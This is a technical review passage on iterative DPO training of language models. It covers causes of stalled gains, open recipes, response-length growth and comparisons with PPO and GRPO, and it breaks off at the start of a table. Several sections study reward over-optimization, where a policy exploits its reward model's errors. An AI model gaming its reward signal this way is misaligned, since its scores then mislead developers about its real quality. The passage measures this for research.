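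The recurring peak at round three may come partly from how researchers read their results. Suppose rounds two, three and four are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1 point. The highest of the three scores will then be about 0.8 points too high on average, and if it falls in round three, the results will look like a peak followed by a decline. The 1.1-point drop in the last MATH result is not much larger than that average error.

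The number three also has no special meaning across these studies, because a round can contain a few thousand pairs or 75,000. None of the studies varied the size of a round while holding total training fixed. Kim and colleagues saw steady gains over five rounds of summarization training.

### Convergence and benchmark ceilings

Some slowing is expected even when everything works, because each round brings the policy closer to its target. A stall is a problem only if the policy could still learn more from the labeler.

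A shortage of unsolved problems explains little of the slowdown. Iterative training on MATH slowed at about 21%, with four-fifths of the test problems unsolved. On GSM8K, the fourth-round policy scored 81.6%, and taking the most common answer among 32 samples raised the score to 88.7%. The policy therefore already gave the right answer more often than any other on many of the problems it missed, and it could have gained several points just by training it to give that answer more consistently.

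Higher scores were also possible on AlpacaEval 2. In the setting where DPO ended at 42.4 after three rounds, POWER-DL scored 49.0 after one. POWER-DL was still improving in its third round, by which point DPO had leveled off.

### Errors in the labels

A more serious possibility is that the policy learns to exploit its labeler. A fixed reward model makes systematic mistakes, and each round gives the policy another chance to find responses that the reward model overrates. If this causes the stall, the labeler's scores should keep rising after an independent judge's scores level off.

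*TPMM-DPO* provides both measurements. After the first round, the reward model UltraRM-13B labeled the pairs and also scored the trained policy's responses to test prompts. The win rates are based on judgments by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The table shows the run with 10% of the labels flipped.

| | SFT model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, familiar kind of prompts | 50.0 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
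| Labeler's score, familiar kind of prompts | 0.582 | 0.613 | 0.621 | 0.589 |
| Win rate, prompts from another dataset | 50.0 | 54.2 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Labeler's score, prompts from another dataset | 0.105 | 0.214 | 0.238 | 0.201 |

In the third round, the policy got worse by both the labeler's standard and the judge's, whereas a policy exploiting the labeler would have improved by the labeler's standard. The randomly flipped labels seem to have caused the decline, since the win rate rose in all three rounds when the labels were clean. The fall from 61.5% to 59.7% is only about one standard error with 1,000 test prompts, but the drop on prompts from the other dataset is much larger.

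The experiment also used higher rates of label flipping, and the paper attributes the results to noise accumulating over rounds. With 70% of labels flipped, the win rate fell from 49.2% to 46.7% and then 42.8%. But most labels are wrong at that rate, so a policy that learns the preferences in the data should get worse every round. The results for 10% and 30% are better evidence of accumulating errors. At 30%, the win rate rose from 53.0% to 55.4% and then fell to 53.2%.

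Chance errors can do harm even if the labeler is unbiased. Rashidinejad and Tian describe two ways this happens when a response appears in very few pairs. A poor response may win its only comparison by luck, and DPO then raises its probability sharply. A good response may also lose by luck, and DPO then lowers its probability even if the starting model rightly favored it. They construct a problem with three possible responses in which DPO has at least a 10% chance of ending up more than 0.15 below the best achievable reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Staying close to the reference model does not prevent this, because a small shift toward the wrong response can be enough to cause the shortfall.

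To address this, POWER-DL makes the labels less certain during training. Each label starts at 1, meaning the chosen response is definitely better, and moves toward the policy's own estimate of the probability that it is. The training signal from a pair therefore weakens unless other pairs support it. The method also drops the reference model, divides log-probabilities by response length and adds a term that favors chosen responses, similar to the one Pang and colleagues used. Removing only the changing labels lowered the one-round AlpacaEval 2 score from 49.0 to 46.9, which was still above DPO's 44.2. The changing labels therefore explain less than half of the advantage over DPO, and the researchers did not test which part of the method kept it improving in the third round.

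Gains also shrank where the labels were nearly exact, so labeler errors cannot be the whole explanation. Pang and colleagues' answer checker can accept a lucky guess on ARC-Challenge, where a random choice is right about a quarter of the time. Lucky guesses are much rarer on GSM8K and MATH, where answers are numbers or formulas, and gains shrank there too.

### Retraining the labeler

Developers could keep the labeler accurate by retraining it on the latest responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with PPO instead of DPO. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labelers and defined the true reward, while the policy trained against much smaller reward models. Each of the four rounds had three steps:

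1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model labeled the pairs.
2. A small reward model learned from these labels.
3. PPO trained the policy for 6,000 steps against the small reward model.

In the first round, the small model's scores and the true reward diverged as the policy moved away from the SFT model. Past a KL divergence of about 200, the true reward collapsed below zero. In later rounds the scores and the true reward agreed much better, and with most designs the true reward stayed positive even past that KL divergence. Retraining the labeler removed most of the exploitation, but the improvement from each round still shrank and leveled off after about three rounds.

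Results also depended on what each round carried over from earlier ones. The best results came from training the reward model on all preference data so far and restarting the policy from the SFT model every round. Training the reward model on only the newest pairs, or on a sample of fixed size, worked less well. Policies that continued from the previous round did worst. They over-optimized early and did not recover, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting each round partway between the last round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

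The parallel with DPO is limited because PPO uses the reward model at every step, so a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors heavily within one round. In iterative DPO, the policy learns only from comparisons between responses that it has already generated. The PPO result shows that a better labeler does not guarantee continued gains, but continuing from an over-trained policy may do less harm in DPO, where Dong and colleagues saw no loss of quality from doing so.

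### Pairs, prompts and the reference model

Useful pairs also become harder to build as the policy improves. On ARC-Challenge, Pang and colleagues collected about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the policy had stopped making mistakes on many of the training questions. The third-round count was this low even though they had raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 to get more wrong answers. With up to 20 pairs per question, 5,000 pairs would make full sets for only 250 of the 7,700 questions. Most of the training questions no longer yielded useful pairs, although the policy still missed 13% of the test questions.

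With a reward model, pairs never run out in this way, since one response nearly always scores higher than another, but the difference may become too small to mean anything. *BideDPO* lists this and overfitting to the automatic scorer as possible reasons for its fourth-round decline, but tests neither. Pairs can also be too easy, as in the runs where Xu, Liu and colleagues kept asking for equally poor rejected responses.

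On MATH, the gains fell from 5.2 points to 2.2 and then 0.9 over successive rounds, even though each round had about 75,000 pairs, the labels were close to exact, the reference model was updated every round and the test was far from its ceiling. This experiment therefore rules out more explanations for the slowdown than the others do, but two remain. The policy saw the same 7,500 problems in every round, so it may have learned their solutions without getting much better at new ones. It may also have reached the limit of what a model of this kind can learn from its own attempts, since a problem it fails 20 times out of 20 gives it no correct solution of its own to reinforce.

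Pang and colleagues suspect that their gains stalled because they used a fixed set of problems. New prompts alone do not prevent a stall, however. Each round of Rashidinejad and Tian's experiment used new prompts, yet DPO gained only 0.2 points in the last round. All the prompts came from the same dataset, so the later ones may have required much the same skills as the earlier ones.

A fixed reference model could also hold the policy back, but gains shrank in all three of Pang and colleagues' series even with a moving reference. Comparisons in *TPMM-DPO* suggest that a reference that lags behind the policy can help, since it gave better results than using the latest policy. The proposed method builds this reference by averaging the parameters of all the policies so far, with learned weights.

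| Reference model | Labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | Clean | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| Weighted average of policies | Clean | 58.2 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Latest policy | 10% flipped | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Weighted average of policies | 10% flipped | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |

These results come from a single small model, and no run kept the SFT model as the reference throughout. Averaging parameters can by itself improve a model, so the gain may not come from the slower movement.

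A policy can keep changing after its quality score levels off, in ways that the score does not reward. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether repeated cycles of DPO amplify personality traits, such as a tendency to talk about luck. When each cycle continued from the previous model, the trait grew stronger or held steady from cycle to cycle in most settings, and in some runs it became extreme. The model's sentences also became much shorter. When cycles did not continue from the previous model, the trait grew in only one configuration, and it stopped growing there after the second cycle.

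### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful measurement would be to score every round's policy with the labeler on the training prompts, and with both the labeler and an independent judge on the same held-out prompts, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of scores at the stall.

| Explanation | Labeler, training prompts | Labeler, held-out prompts | Independent judge, held-out prompts |
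|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited labeler errors | Rises | Rises | Flat or falls |
| Too few new prompts | Rises | Flat | Flat |
| Uninformative pairs or a restrictive reference | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Benchmark ceiling | Rises | Rises | Rises on a harder test |

Two more measurements would help separate the causes in the third row. The first is how often an independent judge agrees with the labels on the newest pairs. If agreement falls toward 50%, the responses in each pair have become too similar in quality to rank reliably. The second is the policy's average margin on new pairs at the start of a round. If the margins are already large, the fixed reference is shrinking the gradient, and resetting it should restart progress.

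Developers could test the cause of a stall, which scores can only suggest, by copying the policy at that round and training each copy for one more round. One copy would continue unchanged as a control, and each of the others would get a single change: a stronger labeler, new prompts from a different source, an updated reference, or more samples per prompt. If a copy started improving again, its change would show what had been holding the policy back. If none did, the policy itself would be the likely limit.

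The usual benchmarks are too small for such a test. At win rates near 40%, detecting a 2-point difference between two branches at two standard errors takes about 4,800 prompts if the two results are independent, six times as many as AlpacaEval 2 contains. Using the same prompts for every branch reduces that number. However, results also vary between training runs, and more prompts cannot remove that noise, so each branch would also need several runs.

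## Open-source recipes

Several teams have released the models, data and settings from their iterative DPO runs so that others can repeat them. Each recipe shows that a full set of choices worked once, with one starting model, but not which of the choices mattered. The recipes also show that responses grew longer quickly over the rounds unless the developers limited their length.

### Three rounds with a small ranker

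The simplest example is Snorkel AI's *Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO*, a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2024. Its model card (the page that accompanies a released model) gives the procedure:

1. Take 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and sample five responses to each from the current model, starting with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2.
2. Rank the five with PairRM, the small preference model from several of the controlled experiments.
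3. Train with DPO on the top response as chosen and the bottom one as rejected.
4. Start again from the resulting model, for three rounds in total.

DPO normally uses its starting model as the reference, so the reference probably moved every round.

Training raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Snorkel AI's model from 14.7% to 30.2%, without correction for length, which placed it third on the public leaderboard at the time. Dong and colleagues later listed length-controlled scores of 17.1% for the starting model and 26.4% for the trained one, which reduces the gain from 15.5 points to 9.3. Snorkel AI had warned in the model card that the GPT-4 Turbo judge favors long responses, that PairRM may do so too, and that the trained model wrote longer ones.

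Sampling 16 responses at answer time and using PairRM to select the best raised the raw score to 34.9. PairRM could therefore still distinguish between the policy's samples after three rounds, and further training on its preferences might have raised the score again. The card includes no comparison run, such as a single round or DPO on UltraFeedback's own pairs. It also gives a GSM8K score of 36.8% but no score for the starting model, so readers cannot tell whether the training that improved the model's chat score lowered its mathematics performance.

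### The *RLHF Workflow* pipeline

Dong and colleagues published enough detail to rerun their whole pipeline, from the Llama 3 8B base model to the finished policy. All three training stages raise the learning rate over the first 3% of steps and then lower it along a cosine curve.

| Stage | Settings |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Public instruction data, one pass, learning rate $2\times10^{-5}$, batches of 32 |
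| Reward model | Llama 3 8B Instruct, ten public preference datasets, one pass, learning rate $2\times10^{-6}$, batches of 512 |
| Sampling, each round | 20,000 new prompts, half of the responses at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, up to 2,048 tokens each |
| Pairing, each round | Best response against worst, dropping pairs in which the two are identical |
| DPO, each round | Two passes, peak learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$, batches of 128, $\beta = 0.1$, the SFT model as reference |

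Three rounds use 60,000 prompts from six public sources. The reward model's ten datasets contain about 849,000 pairs, and GPT-4 labeled about 62% of the pairs.

Anyone rerunning the recipe has to choose the number of samples per prompt, because the paper gives 8 in its description of the sampling strategy and 16 in its paragraph on data generation. The figure of 320,000 responses per round is based on 16. Drawing 8 samples at each temperature would reconcile the two numbers, but the written algorithm divides the 8 between the temperatures. The choice probably affects compute more than quality, since going from 8 to 16 samples widens the expected gap between the best and worst by only about a quarter.

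The second question is whether each round trains on all the pairs so far, as in the written algorithm, or only on the new ones, as the reported saving in training time suggests. Over three rounds, training on all the pairs takes about 1,875 gradient steps, while training only on the new ones takes about 940.

The table compares the SFT model, an offline DPO baseline and the iterative DPO model. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming with short tasks.

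| Test | SFT model | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 10.2 | 22.5 | 31.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 5.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| MT-Bench | 7.69 | 8.17 | 8.46 |
| GSM8K | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| MMLU | 64.7 | 64.5 | 65.3 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 53.4 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| ARC | 61.4 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| MBPP | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Iterative DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO on the chat tests, but the two were never more than 1.4 points apart on the six academic tests. Both scored higher than the SFT model in mathematics and truthfulness and slightly lower in programming. Dong and colleagues believe that the model acquired its abilities during pretraining and fine-tuning, and that preference training on 60,000 prompts only helped it use them.

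The 8.8-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't isolate the value of fresh pairs, because the baseline differed in almost every other respect too. It trained for one pass on Nectar, a public dataset of responses ranked by GPT-4, while the iterative run made two passes per round over responses scored by the reward model. The prompts and the sources of the responses also differed. Dong and colleagues do not say how many Nectar pairs they used, so the amount of data may have differed as well. The labeler alone could account for a gap of this size, since replacing the reward model in the iterative run with UltraRM-13B lowered the score by 10.6 points. A fair control would use the same 60,000 prompts in a single round, with the same reward model labeling the SFT model's responses. Rashidinejad and Tian ran a control of this kind for a different Llama 3 model, and it scored no worse than three rounds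 of training.

The pipeline could also reach scores above 31.3. Dong and colleagues obtained 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard with other starting models and more passes over the data, but the academic scores dropped significantly. They chose which model to present by reading responses to randomly selected prompts. Another team with the same pipeline might have published the model that scored 44.8, so a difference in headline scores between two recipes may reflect only which model each team chose to release.

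### Why responses get longer

The growth in response length begins with the preference data. In UltraFeedback, the largest of the ten datasets used to train Dong and colleagues' reward model, preferred responses average 280 tokens and rejected ones 211. In a dataset built from Reddit comments, the preferred comments are almost twice as long as the rejected ones. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to favor longer responses. In four of the ten datasets, preferred responses tend to be shorter, and Dong and colleagues suggest that three of these datasets partly explain why their reward model favored length less than UltraRM-13B did.

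Even a weak correlation can add up. Suppose that reward and length are jointly normal across the policy's responses to a prompt, with standard deviations $s_r$ and $s_L$ and correlation $\rho$. An ideal round of DPO multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which raises the average length by

$$\frac{\rho\, s_r\, s_L}{\beta}.$$

With $s_r = 1$, $s_L = 100$ tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, a correlation of 0.06 between reward and length, as in Dong and colleagues' reward model, adds 60 tokens, and UltraRM-13B's 0.19 adds 190. This increase happens once with a fixed reference model but repeats every round with a moving one, and it grows if longer responses also vary more in length. In practice, a fixed reference limits length less than this suggests, because the loss has no finite minimum when the labeler always picks the higher-scoring response. Dong and colleagues kept their reference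 fixed and still found that responses became significantly longer than the SFT model's.

Some of the added length is useful. When asked what gremolata is, the offline model answered in one paragraph, while the iteratively trained model listed the ingredients, gave proportions and suggested variations. Dong and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in win rate to this kind of detail and structure. But a judge that rewards detail will also reward padding, so the win rate alone can't show how much of the improvement came from useful detail.

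In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds, resetting the reference model to the latest policy each time. Its responses on AlpacaEval 2 grew from an average of 1,376 characters before training to about 2,060 after one round and about 5,600 after three. By then they contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning. The raw win rate had reached 57.6%, while the length-controlled win rate was 45.5%.

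### Two ways to limit length

Developers can limit response length by changing the preference labels or the loss. Dong and colleagues changed the labels, using the penalty of 0.001 per character described earlier. A response that is 500 characters longer than another must then score more than 0.5 higher to be chosen. The loss stays the same, but in some pairs the shorter response becomes the chosen one.

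Liu and colleagues left the labels alone and added a length term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_t(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_t(y_l|x)}\right] + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round, $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, and $\alpha = 0.02$. Before any training, a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one has a length term of 1, which lowers its gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter response won.

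Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two methods lead to the same kind of policy, because the length-regularized loss is lowest when the policy's implicit reward equals $r - \alpha|y|$, a reward with a length penalty. At about four characters per token, Dong and colleagues' penalty comes to 0.004 per token, a fifth of Liu and colleagues' $\alpha$.

The methods have different effects when the labeler always picks the higher score. Changing the labels can reverse a pair, which trains the policy to prefer the shorter response. The length term leaves the order of the pair unchanged, so with enough training the policy would still come to favor a longer chosen response. The term slows the growth in length within a round, so it depends on stopping early. Liu and colleagues trained for one pass over the data per round.

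| Starting model and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, three rounds | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, three rounds with penalized rewards | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| OpenChat 3.5, before training | 17.7 | 13.0 |
| OpenChat 3.5, DPO on the first round's pairs | 29.6 | 22.1 |
| OpenChat 3.5, three rounds | 45.5 | 18.1 |
| OpenChat 3.5, three rounds with the length term | 50.5 | 20.7 |

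Both methods raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, by 6.8 and 5.0 points. On Arena-Hard, penalizing the rewards lowered the score by 7 points, while the length term raised it by 2.6, about one standard error. Arena-Hard's standard score does not correct for length, which may explain the difference. Dong and colleagues' penalty shortened answers that were already readable and probably removed some detail that the judge rewarded. The length term kept answers from growing to three times the length of GPT-4's, and losing that extra length does little harm. On AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate, which also ignores length, the length term lowered the score from 57.6 to 50.3.

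Liu and colleagues say they improved a 7-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4, based on its score of 50.5% against the GPT-4 Turbo baseline on AlpacaEval 2. Its results on other tests do not support this. It scored 20.7 on Arena-Hard, where Dong and colleagues list 37.9 for a GPT-4 version from June 2023 and 82.6 for GPT-4 Turbo. The second and third rounds of training raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by 21 points but did not raise its Arena-Hard score. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% before training to 65.8% after three rounds.

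The recipe also suited AlpacaEval 2. Liu and colleagues applied no length penalty in the first round because most top models on that benchmark write about 2,000 characters, and their final model averaged 2,045. The benchmark's judge was GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 had ranked the responses in Nectar, the dataset used for the first round's pairs and for training the reward model that labeled the later rounds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only GPT-4 as a stand-in for human judgment, and that length is an imperfect measure of verbosity.

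One recipe includes a control that the others lack. Training on the first round's pairs for three passes gave no significant gain over one pass, so repeated training on the same data does not explain the later improvement. But the second round changed the source of both the responses and the labels. The first round used the top two responses to each Nectar prompt, written by other models and ranked by GPT-4, while the later rounds used the policy's own responses, labeled by the reward model.

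### Support in open libraries

Developers can reproduce any of these recipes without online DPO software, because iterative DPO alternates sampling, scoring and ordinary offline DPO, and each step can run as a separate program. Dong and colleagues used the offline DPO code in TRL, an open library for training language models with preferences and rewards. Snorkel AI formatted its data for a public recipe used to train the Zephyr model.

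Online DPO is different because the policy must generate new responses at every step. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation marked its online DPO trainer as experimental, along with its trainers for PPO and XPO, the exploratory method described earlier. The trainers for offline DPO, GRPO, and RLOO, a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO, were not marked this way. The documentation thus presents offline DPO, the main component of iterative DPO, as stable and online DPO as subject to change. The experimental label does not measure how well a method works, since PPO has the same label as online DPO.

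Hugging Face's online DPO trainer follows the method of Guo and colleagues, according to its *Online DPO Trainer* page. It can generate text with vLLM, the fast sampling software that Dong and colleagues used between rounds. Users can cap the number of new tokens and penalize responses that do not end before the cap. The penalty discourages answers that run on until the limit, but it does not prevent a gradual increase in length below it.

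The XPO trainer combines the DPO loss with a reward model and an exploration bonus. Dong and colleagues added a similar option to their public code after the first release of their paper. Developers can use either one to test the exploration terms that theorists proposed without writing their own training software, but neither comes with evidence that the terms improve a full-sized recipe.

### Narrow tasks in 2026

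Recent projects have used DPO in rounds for specialized tasks, where success is easier to define than in general chat. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activations into many separate signals. The model being trained receives a feature as a vector and explains what kind of text activates it.

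They first fine-tuned the model on existing explanations, then built preference pairs for features it had not seen:

1. The policy writes several explanations of a feature at a high sampling temperature.
2. For each explanation, another language model writes texts that match it.
3. The texts pass through the model under study, and the highest activation of the feature becomes the explanation's score.
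4. The best explanation is the chosen one. The rejected one is the highest-scoring explanation that falls short of the best by a set margin.

If four explanations score 50, 45, 30 and 0 and the margin is 20%, the pair is the explanation scoring 50 (chosen) and the one scoring 30 (rejected). The rejected explanation is plausible but wrong in some important way. Rejected responses of this kind also worked best for Xiao and colleagues when they avoided the worst samples. The filter drops features that have no high-scoring explanation or whose explanations all score about the same.

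The second round repeated the procedure with the updated policy, which also became the reference. For features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first round raised generative accuracy (how often texts written from an explanation activate the feature) by 26% over the fine-tuned model. The second round raised it further and also improved the two other measures tested. Across six combinations of model and layer, the final explanations scored 2.7 to 9.3 points higher on generative accuracy than those written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But no run was trained on a second batch of pairs from the fine-tuned model, so the extra data may explain some of the second round's gain.

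The score also uses only the strongest activation from any of the texts, so an explanation can score well by describing one reliable trigger and omitting the feature's others. In one example, a text written from the trained model's explanation activated a feature more than four times as strongly as the recorded maximum. The researchers count this as a success, but it may also mean that training favors extreme triggers over typical ones. A separate measure of how well explanations identify activating inputs also improved, which suggests that any such problem isn't severe.

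*LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses rounds of DPO to teach legal reasoning to Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. In each round, the small model answers legal questions, and a larger model diagnoses its mistakes and turns them into general instructions for making the same kind of error. The larger model follows one of these instructions to write a flawed answer to a question, then writes a corrected one. The small model judges whether each answer is correct, and the pair enters the training set only if the small model is more confident in the flawed one.

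Neither response in these pairs comes from the policy, so the pairs are off-policy by the usual definition, but the choice of which errors to illustrate and which pairs to keep changes with the policy. With the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as teacher, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about consumer contracts rose from 79% to 96%, close to the teacher's 98%. Its accuracy on a test of statutory reasoning rose from 66% to 73%, but a language-model judge found the reasoning free of errors in only 42% of answers, up from 37%. DPO also did consistently better than supervised fine-tuning alone.

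Li and colleagues ran four rounds on two of the benchmarks, and most of the gain came in the first one or two. They usually needed only 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, and larger training sets helped only marginally. That is a small fraction of the 60,000 prompts in the *RLHF Workflow* recipe, because the task is much narrower, with every question having a yes-or-no answer.

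## Trials against PPO and GRPO

Most of the recipes above were compared with their own starting model or with offline DPO. These comparisons don't show whether reinforcement learning, now the usual way to train models on problems with checkable answers, would have worked better. PPO, GRPO and online DPO all sample from the current policy and score the results, but they turn the scores into updates differently.

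### From scores to updates

PPO samples a batch of responses from the current policy and records the probability of every token. The value model then predicts, at each token, the response's final reward. A token's advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than predicted. In the setting used by two of the projects that *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys, it equals the final reward minus the prediction.

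Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the value model predicts a 40% chance that the policy will answer this prompt correctly. The opening tokens of a correct solution then have an advantage of 0.6. If the solution is on track halfway through and the prediction rises to 0.9, the later tokens have an advantage of 0.1. If the solution instead goes wrong at the last step, those later tokens have an advantage of −0.9, so most of the penalty falls on tokens near the mistake.

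PPO then adjusts the policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token } t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token } t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, PPO gains nothing by raising a good token's probability beyond 1.2 times its original value, so the gradient for that token stops there. This lets developers take several steps on one batch without straying far from the policy that produced it.

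GRPO keeps the clipped objective but drops the value model, which *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes as a cost in both computation and memory. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward $R_i$ with the group. In the notation of *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_g}{\sigma_g},$$

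where $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so GRPO cannot locate a mistake within a solution. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that if training takes only one step per batch, the ratio $\rho_t$ is 1 and the clipping has no effect. GRPO then raises or lowers the log-probability of each response in proportion to its advantage.

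A DPO step raises the log-probability of a pair's chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighting both changes by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the pair's margin. The labeler's scores determine only which response is chosen. The reference model affects the step through the margin, whereas GRPO's KL penalty is a separate term that developers can switch off.

### Eight answers to one prompt

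If a policy writes eight answers to a math problem and three are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625}$, about 0.48. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of $0.625/0.48$, about 1.29, and each wrong one about −0.77. The advantages sum to zero, and all eight answers contribute to the update.

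DPO can form 15 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer from the same samples, but a recipe with one pair per prompt uses two answers and discards six. The direction of the update is the same on average. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, GRPO's gradient is a positively weighted average of the pair gradients that DPO uses. For $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers out of $K$, it equals

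$$\frac{\sqrt{cw}}{K}\,\big(\bar s^{+} - \bar s^{-}\big),$$

where $\bar s^{+}$ and $\bar s^{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the correct and the wrong answers. The table gives the advantages and this overall weight for groups of eight.

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Weight of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
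| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | | 0 |

GRPO and DPO learn nothing from a prompt when all eight answers are right or all are wrong, because GRPO's advantages are zero and DPO has no pair to train on. PPO can still compute nonzero advantages, since its value model may have predicted something other than 0 or 1, but eight wrong answers give it no example of a right one.

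Discarding samples makes DPO's updates less precise. If the gradients of individual answers are equally noisy, an update from one pair has 3.75 times the variance of GRPO's update from all eight answers. Using three pairs with no answer in common reduces the factor to 1.25, so DPO can recover most of the lost information by forming a few more pairs. With two samples per prompt, DPO loses no information relative to GRPO, because GRPO's advantages are then always +1 and −1, regardless of the size of the reward gap.

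With graded scores, GRPO also uses how far each response's score is from the others. For the eight scores in the earlier pairing example, which ran from 2.1 down to −1.0, the best response gets an advantage of 1.45, the worst gets −1.76, and the one that scored 0.7 gets zero. Best-versus-worst pairing gives DPO only the best and worst responses and treats the best as a certain winner.

The updates also diverge as training goes on. DPO reduces the weight of a pair once the policy separates its two answers by a wide margin relative to the reference model. GRPO updates the policy as strongly in the last step as in the first, as long as a group contains both right and wrong answers.

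### The first comparisons

In 2024, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* compared the two methods, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tried to separate the effects of the data, the training procedure and the loss. That same year, Guo and colleagues' human raters preferred online DPO to PPO-style training on summarization. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, objects that the first two papers cover only two or three algorithms, and that papers in this field usually differ in their base models, datasets and tests.

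PPO was also a less reliable baseline than its reputation suggested. *Back to Basics* (2024) found that REINFORCE, a much older and simpler reinforcement learning method, beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points in win rate. RLOO, a version that compares several samples per prompt, also beat DPO. Results comparing PPO and GRPO conflict too. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, one replication project found PPO significantly better than GRPO in accuracy and reward, while another reported substantial gains with GRPO. Whether DPO matches reinforcement learning therefore depends on which method and implementation it is compared with.

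Li tried to remove these differences by running every algorithm in one framework, with the same model family (Qwen2.5 Instruct) and optimizer. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the GSM8K training problems, but the set was fixed, so this was offline DPO. GRPO sampled four answers per prompt during training.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO 49.1%, averaged over three runs. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions reached 54.4%. GRPO's advantage disappeared on MATH, where the five methods tested all finished within 0.54 points of one another, less than the standard error of a single score. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO on GSM8K, 34.0% to 32.5%. The study has no GRPO results for its two larger models. Li attributes much of the spread in GSM8K scores to how reliably a model puts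 its answer in the expected format.

The 8.9-point gap could come from the loss or from fresh sampling, since GRPO differed from DPO in both. Li reads the gap as partly contradicting a theoretical result that GRPO and DPO are equivalent. But the equivalence for the worked prompt holds for two updates on the same samples, whereas GRPO and DPO trained on different samples here. The study also lists online DPO among 20 DPO variants, none of which significantly beat the original. Those runs differed only in their loss, so the result is probably weak evidence about sampling fresh pairs.

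### Iterative DPO on competition mathematics

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested iterative DPO with fresh pairs soon after DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning on checkable answers popular. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained heavily on mathematics. They took prompts from the MATH training set and NuminaMath, a large public collection of problems, and scored the answers with a rule. For iterative DPO, they sampled several responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst, while for reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) they trained only on the best.

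RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1* release includes two models trained with DPO, and their scores are easy to mix up. The models labeled "Zero" started directly from the base model, while the DPO model without that label first went through supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Started from | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 52.4 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 52.5 | 16.7 | 30.2 |
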